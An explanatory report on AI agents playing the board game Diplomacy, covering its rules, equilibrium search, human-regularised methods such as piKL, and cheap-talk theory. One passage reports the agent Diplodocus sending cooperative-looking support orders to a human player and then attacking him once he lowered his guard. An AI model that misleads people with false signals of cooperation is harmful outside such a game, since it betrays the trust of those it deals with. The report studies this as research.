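# How AI agents negotiate when orders are concealed and promises do not bind

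## How Diplomacy works and what its players cannot see

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Each player runs one country and tries to win control of the continent. Before every move, the players talk in private and may promise one another anything. They then write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same moment. The rules do not penalise broken promises. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the game to study how computer programs bargain when nobody can check a promise before relying on it.

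Allan Calhamer, who had studied nineteenth-century European history at Harvard, finished Diplomacy in 1954. The major companies rejected it, and in 1959 he paid for the first 500 sets himself. Calhamer recalled in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974) that the freedom to lie came up "almost incidentally". It was true to international affairs, and it also saved trouble, because a rule binding players to their alliances would have brought contract law into the game, as some inventors of variants later discovered.

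### The board, the turn and the four orders

The map has 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. The seven countries, or powers, are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Russia starts with four supply centres and the others with three each, which leaves twelve that no power controls. A power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, so a player who gains centres can field more units to take others. The first to control 18, a majority, wins. In the current edition, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw that decides who plays which country.

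Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Each turn begins with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and a quarter of an hour on later ones. Players can go off into other rooms, spread rumours, make threats and even sign documents, but nothing they say or sign binds them. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Players then have about five minutes to write one order for each of their units, and they read all the orders out together. A legal order is binding even if the player wrote it by mistake. After the Fall turn, powers that have gained centres build new units and powers that have lost centres remove some, again in writing and without discussion.

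A unit can do one of four things. It can hold, which means staying where it is. It can move to a neighbouring province, which is an attack if another unit is there. It can support another unit, giving up its own move to add its strength to that unit's move or defence, provided that it could itself have moved into the province in question. The supported unit may belong to another player. If it is a fleet at sea, it can convoy an army from one coast to another, and several fleets can form a chain. For example, two English fleets and a French one can carry an English army from London to Tunis in a single turn, but if an enemy dislodges any of the three, the army stays in London.

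All units are equally strong, and a province has room for only one. When forces of equal strength head for the same province, none of them gets in. Players call this a standoff or a bounce.

### A contest for Burgundy

Burgundy borders Paris and Marseilles, where France starts with armies, and Munich, where Germany starts with one. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, used a fight over this province to explain the game. Suppose France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy. If the German army in Munich holds, the French army moves in. If Germany has also ordered its army to Burgundy, the two armies bounce and Burgundy stays empty. France can order Marseilles to support the move from Paris, which makes it two against one. But an attack on a supporting unit cuts its support, even if the attack fails. If Italy sends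 an army from Piedmont against Marseilles, the fight for Burgundy is one against one again.

The same arithmetic applies when more units join. Suppose Italy stays out, Germany has a second army in the Ruhr, and England has an army in Belgium. Both provinces border Burgundy.

| Orders | France | Germany | Who enters Burgundy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Munich both move to Burgundy | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
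| Marseilles also supports Paris | 2 | 1 | France |
| Marseilles supports Paris, but Piedmont attacks Marseilles | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
| Marseilles supports Paris, Ruhr supports Munich | 2 | 2 | Nobody |
| As in the row above, and Belgium supports Paris | 3 | 2 | France |
| Marseilles supports Paris, Ruhr and Belgium support Munich | 2 | 3 | Germany |

In the last two rows, the English army decides the outcome. France will have asked England for help, and Germany very likely will have too. England can promise to help both. France learns which promise was true when the players read out their orders, and by then it can't change its own.

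An ally can also fail France without meaning to. A support order must exactly match the move it supports. If an army in Bohemia supports Munich's move to Silesia, and Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support has no effect. A late change of plan or a misheard province therefore does the same damage as a lie. In one of Renegade Game Studios' worked examples, Russia falsely tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin, and neither can move.

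A player also cannot refuse support. In another of the rulebook's cases, Austria orders armies from Serbia and Vienna into empty Budapest, intending them to bounce so that two armies guard three provinces. A Russian army in Galicia supports the army from Serbia, which therefore enters Budapest and leaves Serbia empty.

No player can get from three or four units to 18 centres against neighbours who defend each other like this. Anthony and colleagues consider it impossible, by design, to win without help from other players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) is slightly more cautious, calling cooperation "almost essential". Only one player can win outright, so every alliance that aims at victory must eventually end. The players also have good reason to gang up on whoever is ahead. Calhamer had noticed the same thing in the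 card game Hearts, which was at its best when everyone else cooperated against the leader.

As a result, many games have no winner. The surviving players may agree to a draw, and in the collection of 156,468 human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) assembled for *No Press Diplomacy*, 60.1% ended that way, against 39.9% with a single winner. Gray and colleagues describe two common ways to score a draw. One gives every survivor an equal share. The other, sum-of-squares scoring, squares each player's number of centres and divides by the total of all the squares:

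$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres, equal sharing gives each a third, while sum-of-squares gives them about 66%, 23% and 11%. Sum-of-squares rewards a large position even without a win, which changes what an ally can gain from a late betrayal. Under both methods the seven players' scores add up to one, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. Researchers often compare an agent's result with that figure.

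### With talk and without it

In full-press Diplomacy, the standard game, players can talk freely in private. In no-press Diplomacy they send no messages, and in public-press Diplomacy everyone sees every message. All three versions use the same pieces, map and orders.

Players who cannot talk can still use their orders as signals, and Paquette and colleagues list several ways they do this. A player who supports a neighbour's unit is proposing an alliance, and one who masses units on a border is threatening war. Some versions of the game even accept orders that cannot work. Russia might hint that France should attack England by ordering its army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, even though the army is too far from London to help.

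*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) points out that the next position on the board depends only on the orders. Talk affects the game only if it changes what someone orders. This makes Diplomacy convenient for experiments, since researchers can take two agents that choose moves in the same way, let only one communicate, and count each agent's wins.

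### Four things a player may not know

Diplomacy players can see every unit on the board and who controls each centre, and after each turn they learn what every unit was ordered to do. They cannot see the orders that the other six players are writing for the current turn. Poker is the reverse, because players can see each other's bets but not each other's cards.

Hidden actions of this sort are one of four kinds of concealment that matter in negotiation. The second is hidden intentions. England may intend to support France while the two are talking, then decide against it ten minutes later. When the orders are revealed, France sees that England's unit in Belgium gave no support, but still cannot tell whether England lied, changed its mind or misunderstood the request. The third is hidden identity, as in the game Werewolf, where a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. The fourth is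 hidden values, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, which are usually the secret in ordinary bargaining.

In traditional game theory usage, which the lecture notes *Bayesian Games* follow, players have imperfect information when they are uncertain about what others have done, and incomplete information when they are uncertain about others' payoffs. Diplomacy is a game of imperfect information because players commit to their orders simultaneously, without seeing anyone else's. Good play therefore has to be partly random. If Germany always knew when France would move to Burgundy, it could always block the move. In full-press games, players also cannot see the private conversations of others. Those conversations, unlike the orders, are never revealed.

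A secret price or a secret team is a matter of incomplete information. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), John Harsanyi extended the idea to uncertainty about what strategies others have and what they know. He also found a way to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. The analyst adds an imaginary player, nature, who moves first and picks, say, whether the seller's costs are high or low. Only the seller sees this move. The buyer's uncertainty about the seller is now uncertainty about an earlier move, which the buyer can reason about with probabilities.

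Intentions do not fit neatly under either term. If everyone knows what England wants, then England's intention is a future action, and France can try to predict it from England's interests. In principle Diplomacy is like this, because the rules define winning. But real players sometimes have other aims. Paquette and colleagues mention players who make bad moves to avenge a perceived slight, and Calhamer had met Hearts players who only protected second place. Anyone facing such opponents has to guess their aims as well as their orders.

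### Why AI researchers chose this game

An AI agent is a program that takes in a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of the agents in this report use neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a person. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which allows it to write and answer messages.

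In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Paquette and colleagues gave their Diplomacy agent a point for each supply centre it took and subtracted one for each it lost. They averaged this with an end-of-game reward of 34 points for a solo win, or part of those points for a draw. The agent trained by self-play, that is, against copies of itself. One network commanded all seven powers and learned from what happened to each.

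Self-play had already done very well in chess, Go and two-player poker. These are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that certain self-play methods, given enough computing power, will find a strategy for such a game that no opponent can beat on average. Communication has no value in these games, because neither side has any reason to believe the other. AI had also beaten experts at poker with more than two players, but Anthony and colleagues thought this a weaker test of many-sided play than it looks, because players often fold until only two remain and the rules forbid collusion. In the card game Hanabi, another common test, everyone is on the same side and has no motive to mislead.

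Diplomacy falls between these cases. Its players need each other but cannot all succeed, as in many business deals and most politics. Researchers began working on Diplomacy programs in the 1980s, well before computers mastered Go, but for decades the programs relied on hand-written rules and played far below human standard. One obstacle was the size of the game, which has at least 10<sup>21</sup> legal combinations of orders in a turn. Another was conversation, until language models became good enough to hold one. By 2025, researchers were studying the conversations themselves. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the messages of people and language models into eight tactics, from reasoning about moves to compliments and apologies.

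The guarantee that comes with self-play in chess does not hold in Diplomacy. An agent that has only ever cooperated with copies of itself may learn habits that work perfectly with those copies but make no sense to a human ally. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that unlimited computing power would not necessarily fix this. A chess program can beat people without accounting for how they usually play, but if a Diplomacy program does the same, other players may refuse to support its moves.

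## Choosing orders when everyone orders at once

Before an agent can decide what to promise, it needs a way to choose orders while six other players try to guess them. Researchers first worked on this problem in no-press Diplomacy. One method they developed there, piKL, later helped choose moves for Cicero, an agent Meta built for the full game.

### Why good play is partly random

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two supply centres, A or B, and the defender's single unit can guard only one. Both players write their orders in secret. The attacker gains 2 for taking A, 1 for taking B, and nothing if the target is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

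If the defender always guards A, the attacker will notice and take B every turn, gaining 1 each time. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker can attack A every turn and gain 2 half the time, which also averages 1. The defender does better by guarding A just often enough that attacking either centre gains the same on average. When the defender guards A with probability *p*, attacking A gains 2(1 − *p*) on average and attacking B gains *p*. These are equal when *p* is two thirds, and the attacker then expects to gain 2/3 per turn whichever centre it attacks.

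The attacker has to be unpredictable too. If it strikes A with probability *q*, the defender expects to lose 1 − *q* by guarding A and 2*q* by guarding B. These losses are equal when *q* is one third. So the attacker strikes B, the less valuable centre, twice as often as A, because the defender usually guards A.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that leaves the choice partly to chance. These two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own. Each side benefits from hiding its order. If the defender had to show its order first, it would guard A and lose B, which is worth 1. The attacker would gain nothing if it had to show its order first.

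Anthony and colleagues found the same effect in real agents. When they made their Diplomacy agents randomise less, the agents were easier to exploit.

### Far too many orders to check

The two-centre game can be solved with a few lines of algebra, but Diplomacy is much too big to solve that way. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with 17 units has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations of orders. Anthony and colleagues estimate that all seven players together have between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup> possible combinations a turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

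Most combinations of orders are useless, and the good ones can be very hard to find. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which France would be doing well, except that Austria has exactly two sets of orders that dislodge a unit in Tyrolia. If Austria chose at random, it would find one of them about once in a million tries. Support orders cause much of the difficulty because a support has to match another unit's move. If a program changes one order at a time, its results may not improve until it happens to change both the move and the support.

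Human games can be used to avoid this problem, because people rarely consider the useless combinations. DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues built in 2019, was the first Diplomacy agent to learn from human games with a deep neural network. It learned to predict the orders in their collection of games, and it played the orders it predicted. DipNet easily beat the earlier rule-based programs. Gray and colleagues report that it predicted 60.5% of human orders correctly.

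Imitation is limited because an imitator cannot tell which of the moves it copies are mistakes. Paquette and colleagues tried to improve DipNet by self-play, with little success. Anthony and colleagues tried again with a better network and also had little success.

### Responding to what opponents do

Anthony and colleagues made self-play work in 2020 with a method called best response policy iteration. A best response is whatever scores highest against a given set of opponents. Nobody can compute one exactly in Diplomacy, so the program estimates it. It uses a network to sample several plausible sets of orders for its own power and several for the other six. It tries each of its own candidates against the same samples of opposing orders, uses a second network to estimate the final score from each position one turn later, and plays the candidate with the highest average estimate. The researchers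 then trained new networks on these games and repeated the process.

Responding only to the opponent's latest strategy can produce an endless cycle. In the two-centre game, the best response to a defender who guards A is to strike B. The defender then guards B, and the attacker switches back to A. Fictitious play, an old remedy, responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In two-player zero-sum games the players' averages approach an equilibrium, which here means that the defender guards A two thirds of the time and the attacker strikes it one third of the time. In their strongest version, Anthony and colleagues imitated this by drawing the opponents' orders from networks saved at earlier stages of training.

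One such agent averaged 19.4% in games against six copies of DipNet, where an equal player would get 14.3%. A single DipNet playing against six of the new agents got 0.8%. The version that responded only to the latest network also improved steadily, which surprised the researchers. Their best-response estimates were noisy, and in tests on a simpler game the noise seemed to help. All the agents remained fairly easy to exploit, though, and an opponent built specially to beat them could win 48% of the time.

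### SearchBot and regret matching

Gray and colleagues' agent, SearchBot, starts from an imitation network called the blueprint and adds a calculation before every move. They trained the blueprint on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, the blueprint generates a short list of likely sets of orders for every power, usually with five times as many sets as the power has units. SearchBot then treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one set of orders from its list. It assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint for the next two or three rounds of movement, and a value network estimates the players' final scores from there.

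To find an equilibrium of this small game, SearchBot uses regret matching, an algorithm that had already worked well in poker. The program plays the small game against itself hundreds or thousands of times. For each option it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better that option would have done than the mix the player was using:

$$R^{t+1}(a) = R^{t}(a) + v(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi^{t}(a')\,v(a')$$

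Here *v*(*a*) is what option *a* would have scored against the orders the other players chose in round *t*, and the sum is the average score of the player's current mix, π. In the next round the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret, leaving out any option whose regret is negative. If no regret is positive, all options are equally likely.

In the two-centre game, the attacker's regrets start at zero, so it tosses a coin. If the defender guards A, striking A would have gained 0 and striking B would have gained 1, while the coin toss was worth 0.5 on average. The regret for A falls to −0.5 and the regret for B rises to 0.5, so the attacker strikes B for certain in the second round. If the defender now guards B, the attacker gains nothing, while striking A would have gained 2. The regret for A rises to 1.5 and the regret for B stays at 0.5, so the attacker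 strikes A with probability 3/4 in the third round. The defender tracks its own regrets in the same way. Both players' probabilities keep changing from round to round, but their averages settle at the equilibrium.

This works even when the lists are long. Seven players with 25 candidates each can combine them in about six billion ways. In each round, SearchBot samples one choice per player and compares only each player's own 25 candidates against that sample, which makes 175 comparisons.

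With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better on average by committing in advance to a single option. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, but Gray and colleagues found that in practice regret matching came close to a Nash equilibrium of the small game.

In one published search of the opening turn, the calculation changed which opening Turkey was most likely to play. The blueprint gave a 62% chance to the opening in which Turkey's army in Smyrna moves to Constantinople, and 25% to the one in which it moves to Armenia, next to Russia's centre at Sevastopol. The search estimated that Turkey would end with a score of 0.138 after the move to Armenia and 0.128 after the move to Constantinople. It raised the chance of the Armenia opening to 83% and cut that of the Constantinople opening to 3%.

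Against six copies of DipNet, the blueprint alone averaged 20.2%, while SearchBot, which adds a single turn of search, averaged 51.1%. Gray and colleagues then entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games on webDiplomacy. It averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. They fixed bugs and updated the agent during the three months of play, so the score combines results from several versions.

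The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also looked for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of the same program. Over 35 games each, the two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. All their points against SearchBot came from games they played as France.

SearchBot was weaker in endgames. When one power was about to win and the others needed to unite, it sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, gave it 2 out of 10 for a game in which it did this as France. Gray and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that players have many units by then, so the short list may not contain any orders that would save the game. Another is that the network takes in only the current position and the latest moves, which makes it poor at predicting how a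 neighbour will behave after an attack.

### Why self-play can fail among people

SearchBot still depended on human games. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without any human games, starting its networks from random settings. On each turn of a self-play game, one network proposes orders and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them. A value network learns to predict the score at that equilibrium, and the proposal network learns to suggest the orders used in it.

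A network that starts with random weights may never suggest a good order, so DORA also varies sets of orders that are already doing well. It picks a place on the map and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best variation improves on the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to its list of candidates.

The researchers first tested this on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA, which had learned nothing from human players, played 26 games against top players of that version. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. However, an opponent that the researchers trained specifically against DORA won about 90% of the time, so DORA's play was still some way from an equilibrium.

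In the seven-player game the results were very different:

| One agent | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA does badly among SearchBots, and SearchBot does even worse among DORAs, so neither is the better player in general. The last two rows show two versions of DORA that came from the same program and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each did very badly among copies of the other.

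The likely explanation is that seven-player Diplomacy has many incompatible equilibria. Suppose an Austrian army and a Russian army can take a province from Turkey if one moves in and the other supports it. "Austria moves and Russia supports" is an equilibrium, because either player would ruin the attack by changing alone. "Russia moves and Austria supports" is another. If Austria has learned the first and Russia the second, both armies try to move in and neither succeeds. In the reverse case, each supports a move that the other doesn't make.

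This cannot happen in the two-centre game because, as Anthony and colleagues point out, equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. Each side can work out an equilibrium strategy alone, and the two strategies will still form an equilibrium together. In Diplomacy, an agent has to find the equilibrium that its neighbours are playing.

Human players have their own habits about who supports whom and what a move means. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games that DORA had played against people, without knowing which agent they were judging. One noted that DORA, playing as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack, and thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. Another wrote that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Such play might be reasonable among copies of DORA, since they have learned to expect it.

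Starting from human play and then improving by self-play helps only partly. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one agent this way, and it averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots. But Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that this agent predicted only 37.8% of human orders correctly, and DORA only 29.1%. Once training rewards something other than resemblance to people, nothing keeps the agent playing like them.

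### Staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a way to hold an agent near human play while it searches for better moves. Their method, piKL, maximises the expected value of a mix of orders minus a penalty for differing from an imitation network:

$$\text{expected value} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

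Here π is the agent's mix and τ is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent puts more weight on orders that people rarely give. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for differing from τ.

If *Q*(*a*) is the average value of an order against what the other players are doing, the best mix has a simple form:

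$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent takes the probability that a human would choose each order, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the order's value, and rescales the results to add up to one. Each order's value depends on the other players' mixes, so the agent still has to go through many rounds, much as regret matching does, and its probabilities gradually approach those given by this formula.

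Suppose people choose a safe order 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and that the safe order is worth 0 and the bold one 1. With λ at 1, the safe order has a weight of 0.9 and the bold one 0.1 × *e*, or about 0.27. Dividing each by their total gives about 0.77 and 0.23. Other values of λ work the same way:

| λ | Safe order | Bold order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
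| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

The agent copies people when λ is large and chooses whichever orders score best when λ is small. An order that people never give keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

Differences in value are much smaller in Diplomacy, so the useful settings of λ are smaller too. In SearchBot's opening search for Turkey, the move to Armenia had a value only 0.01 higher than the move to Constantinople, and the blueprint gave it less than half the probability. If those values stayed fixed, piKL with λ at 0.1 would still choose Constantinople clearly more often than Armenia. At 0.01 it would choose Armenia slightly more often, and at 0.001 it would hardly ever choose Constantinople.

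To some extent, an agent can play more like a human without losing strength. With λ at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In chess and Go, adding search to an imitation network made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. People plan ahead too, and pure imitation seems to miss some of that planning.

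### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with self-play to make an agent called Diplodocus. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, so Diplodocus allows for some players who stick closely to human habits and others who mostly pursue the best score. It chooses its own orders with a very low λ, so it expects fairly human play from others but puts more weight on the score itself. The imitation network it stays close to is fixed during training, which prevents the drift that spoiled earlier agents.

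The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, of which Diplodocus-High stayed closer to human play in training. They tested both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, alongside DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to score as highly as possible against the imitation network. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. They had five minutes a turn. Their hourly wage did not depend on results, which gave them less reason to collude. Each game was meant to end at a random point from 1909 onwards, but the contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

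| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the power each player was given. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

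Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group, but say the results do not prove it better than the best people. Its four-point lead over BRBot could easily be luck, although the gap was much wider in games among programs, at 28% or 29% against 18%. The lead over DORA is less likely to be luck, since Diplodocus-High scored twice as much, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Both agents look only one turn ahead, so knowing how people play evidently matters a great deal. It is less clear from the tournament how much piKL adds to simply training against an imitation network, as BRBot did.

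The three experts who reviewed the games all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which version. One described Diplodocus-Low as "Exceptional" and another described it as "Very weak". Each expert saw a different set of seven games for each agent, which may explain some of the disagreement.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes Markus Zijlstra's description of Diplodocus's style. Zijlstra is an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus played it as a naval power in the early game and attacked Scandinavia. This left the border with France weak, but most French players did not attack. Zijlstra thinks this was because a Germany with fleets did not look like a threat to them. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned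 its whole homeland, which meant it could not build new units, and later fought its way back to a very strong position.

Zijlstra learned from this and, when under attack, now heads for places that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of putting his home centres first. He has not adopted the German opening, even though he suspects it would raise his average, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see a general pattern in which agents that maximise their average score accept an occasional disaster, while experienced people keep a margin of safety. They also call Diplodocus superhuman, which the tournament did not establish.

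### A language model that gives orders

All these agents used networks designed for Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead. For each unit in turn, the program gives the model a description of the board in words and the orders it has already chosen, and the model chooses that unit's order. The model therefore makes a series of choices among a few dozen orders each, rather than one choice among an enormous number of combinations.

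The language model still had to learn which orders were good. Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and used piKL to calculate the value of the orders in them. They then fine-tuned the language model (trained it further) on this material so that its choices approached the mix piKL would recommend. Because the model had learned from the search in advance, it could play without searching on each turn.

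Fine-tuning and ordering one unit at a time were both necessary. Against six DipNets, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it ordered all its units at once, and fine-tuning raised this only to 0.8%. When the model ordered one unit at a time, it scored 9.9% untrained and 29.4% after fine-tuning.

DipLLM also did slightly better than Cicero's move-choosing network in a pool of five agents, with 23.0% against 20.8%, though Cicero played without its usual search. In a separate test where Cicero did use search, a single DipLLM still won more than its one-seventh share of games against six Cicero agents. Xu and colleagues report using 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they estimated Cicero's figure from the number of processors it used. They did not test DipLLM against people, so it is unclear whether it accounts for human habits as well as Diplodocus does.

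### Speaking through orders

When players cannot talk, they have to signal through their orders. A friendly order restricts a player more than a friendly word does, because a supporting unit cannot move that turn, and a player who builds a fleet instead of an army is left with the fleet for years of game time.

*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure what a player's orders imply about its relationship with each other player. The method fixes one player's orders, simulates the next turn many times with the others choosing as they normally would, and averages how well each player does. In one example, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople while attacking Venice. These orders raise Turkey's prospects and lower Italy's, so both can infer that Austria is siding with Turkey against Italy.

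A signal also has to be selective. One expert who reviewed the tournament admired how BRBot, playing Russia, pulled an army back from Warsaw to Moscow in autumn 1901. But BRBot made friendly gestures to everyone, which the expert considered no better than making none, and it still attacked when it saw an opening. Some of its support orders even suggested that a neighbour could take BRBot's own supply centres. The same expert found Diplodocus-Low's signals much more human, and another praised it for signalling with its builds and supporting its allies' moves accurately.

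A build can reveal a player's plans to opponents. In one game that Goff reviewed for Gray and colleagues, SearchBot played Russia and seemed to signal an alliance with Turkey successfully, which impressed him. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. Goff thought an army would have been better placed and would not have warned Turkey of Russia's plans.

Orders can also mislead. In a game where Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy, Diplodocus moved early into one of his home centres, which players normally take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they stood. The supports had no tactical purpose, and he read them as an offer to work together. He told Dharna and colleagues that when he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack on me".

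A human player who did this would probably have planned it, but Diplodocus could have done it without a plan. It computes a new equilibrium every turn, looking one turn ahead, and one of the experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances each time. Supporting Austria could have been its best order until Zijlstra let his guard down, when attacking him became better. We can't tell from his account whether the attack was planned, and it would have looked the same to him either way.

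## When a promise that does not bind is worth believing

A Diplomacy player gives up nothing by promising support, so it is not obvious why anyone should believe the promise. According to game theory, whether the promise carries information depends on whether the player would gain by keeping it and whether they would gain by making it falsely.

### Cheap talk, commitments, threats and promises

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin point out that such talk is called cheap only because sending a message has no direct effect on anyone's result. The listener cannot check the message but may still act on it. If France believes England's promise that its army in Belgium will support an attack on Burgundy, the consequences can be large for both countries.

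A commitment prevents the speaker from doing otherwise, or makes doing otherwise worse for them. Speakers threaten harm if the listener does something unwelcome, and promise something the listener wants, usually in return for a favour. When threats and promises are cheap talk, the speaker remains free to ignore them. Suppose Austria threatens to send every unit against Italy if Italy attacks, even if this lets Russia take Budapest. If Italy attacks anyway, Austria will probably prefer to defend Budapest, and Italy may have guessed this. A promise, by contrast, has to be carried out after it has worked. Once France has helped England into Belgium, England has what it wanted and still owes its side of the deal.

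Farrell and Rabin begin with talk about facts that only the speaker knows. A firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and only the applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

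Between these extremes, vague statements can be believed when precise ones cannot, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants the firm to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The firm cannot trust an exact figure, because she would inflate it. But it can trust her to say "low" or "high" if the boundary is at 0.3. The firm then estimates her ability at 0.15 if she says "low" and 0.65 if she says "high". If her ability is 0.2, she wants the firm to think it is 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, she honestly says "low". The more she wants to exaggerate, the less she can convey, and in this example she can convey nothing once she wants to add 0.25 or more.

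A rational firm need not listen to Sally. If it ignores everything she says, she may as well talk at random, and the firm is then right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd among people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

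### Two tests for a statement about plans

Diplomacy players have private facts to trade, such as what Russia just told them, but much of their talk is about what they will do next. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such statements. A statement is self-committing if the listener's belief in it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

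Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, the town has three equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second one. Her statement passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she has a reason to go too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would eat alone.

A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is not worth believing. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners, Susan and Roberto, get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner gets 1 more by slacking, whatever the other does, so Susan has no reason to keep a promise to work hard. She would also like Roberto to believe the promise even if it is false.

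Robert Aumann described a less obvious case in 1990. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin call Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. It takes two people to catch a stag. The table gives Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

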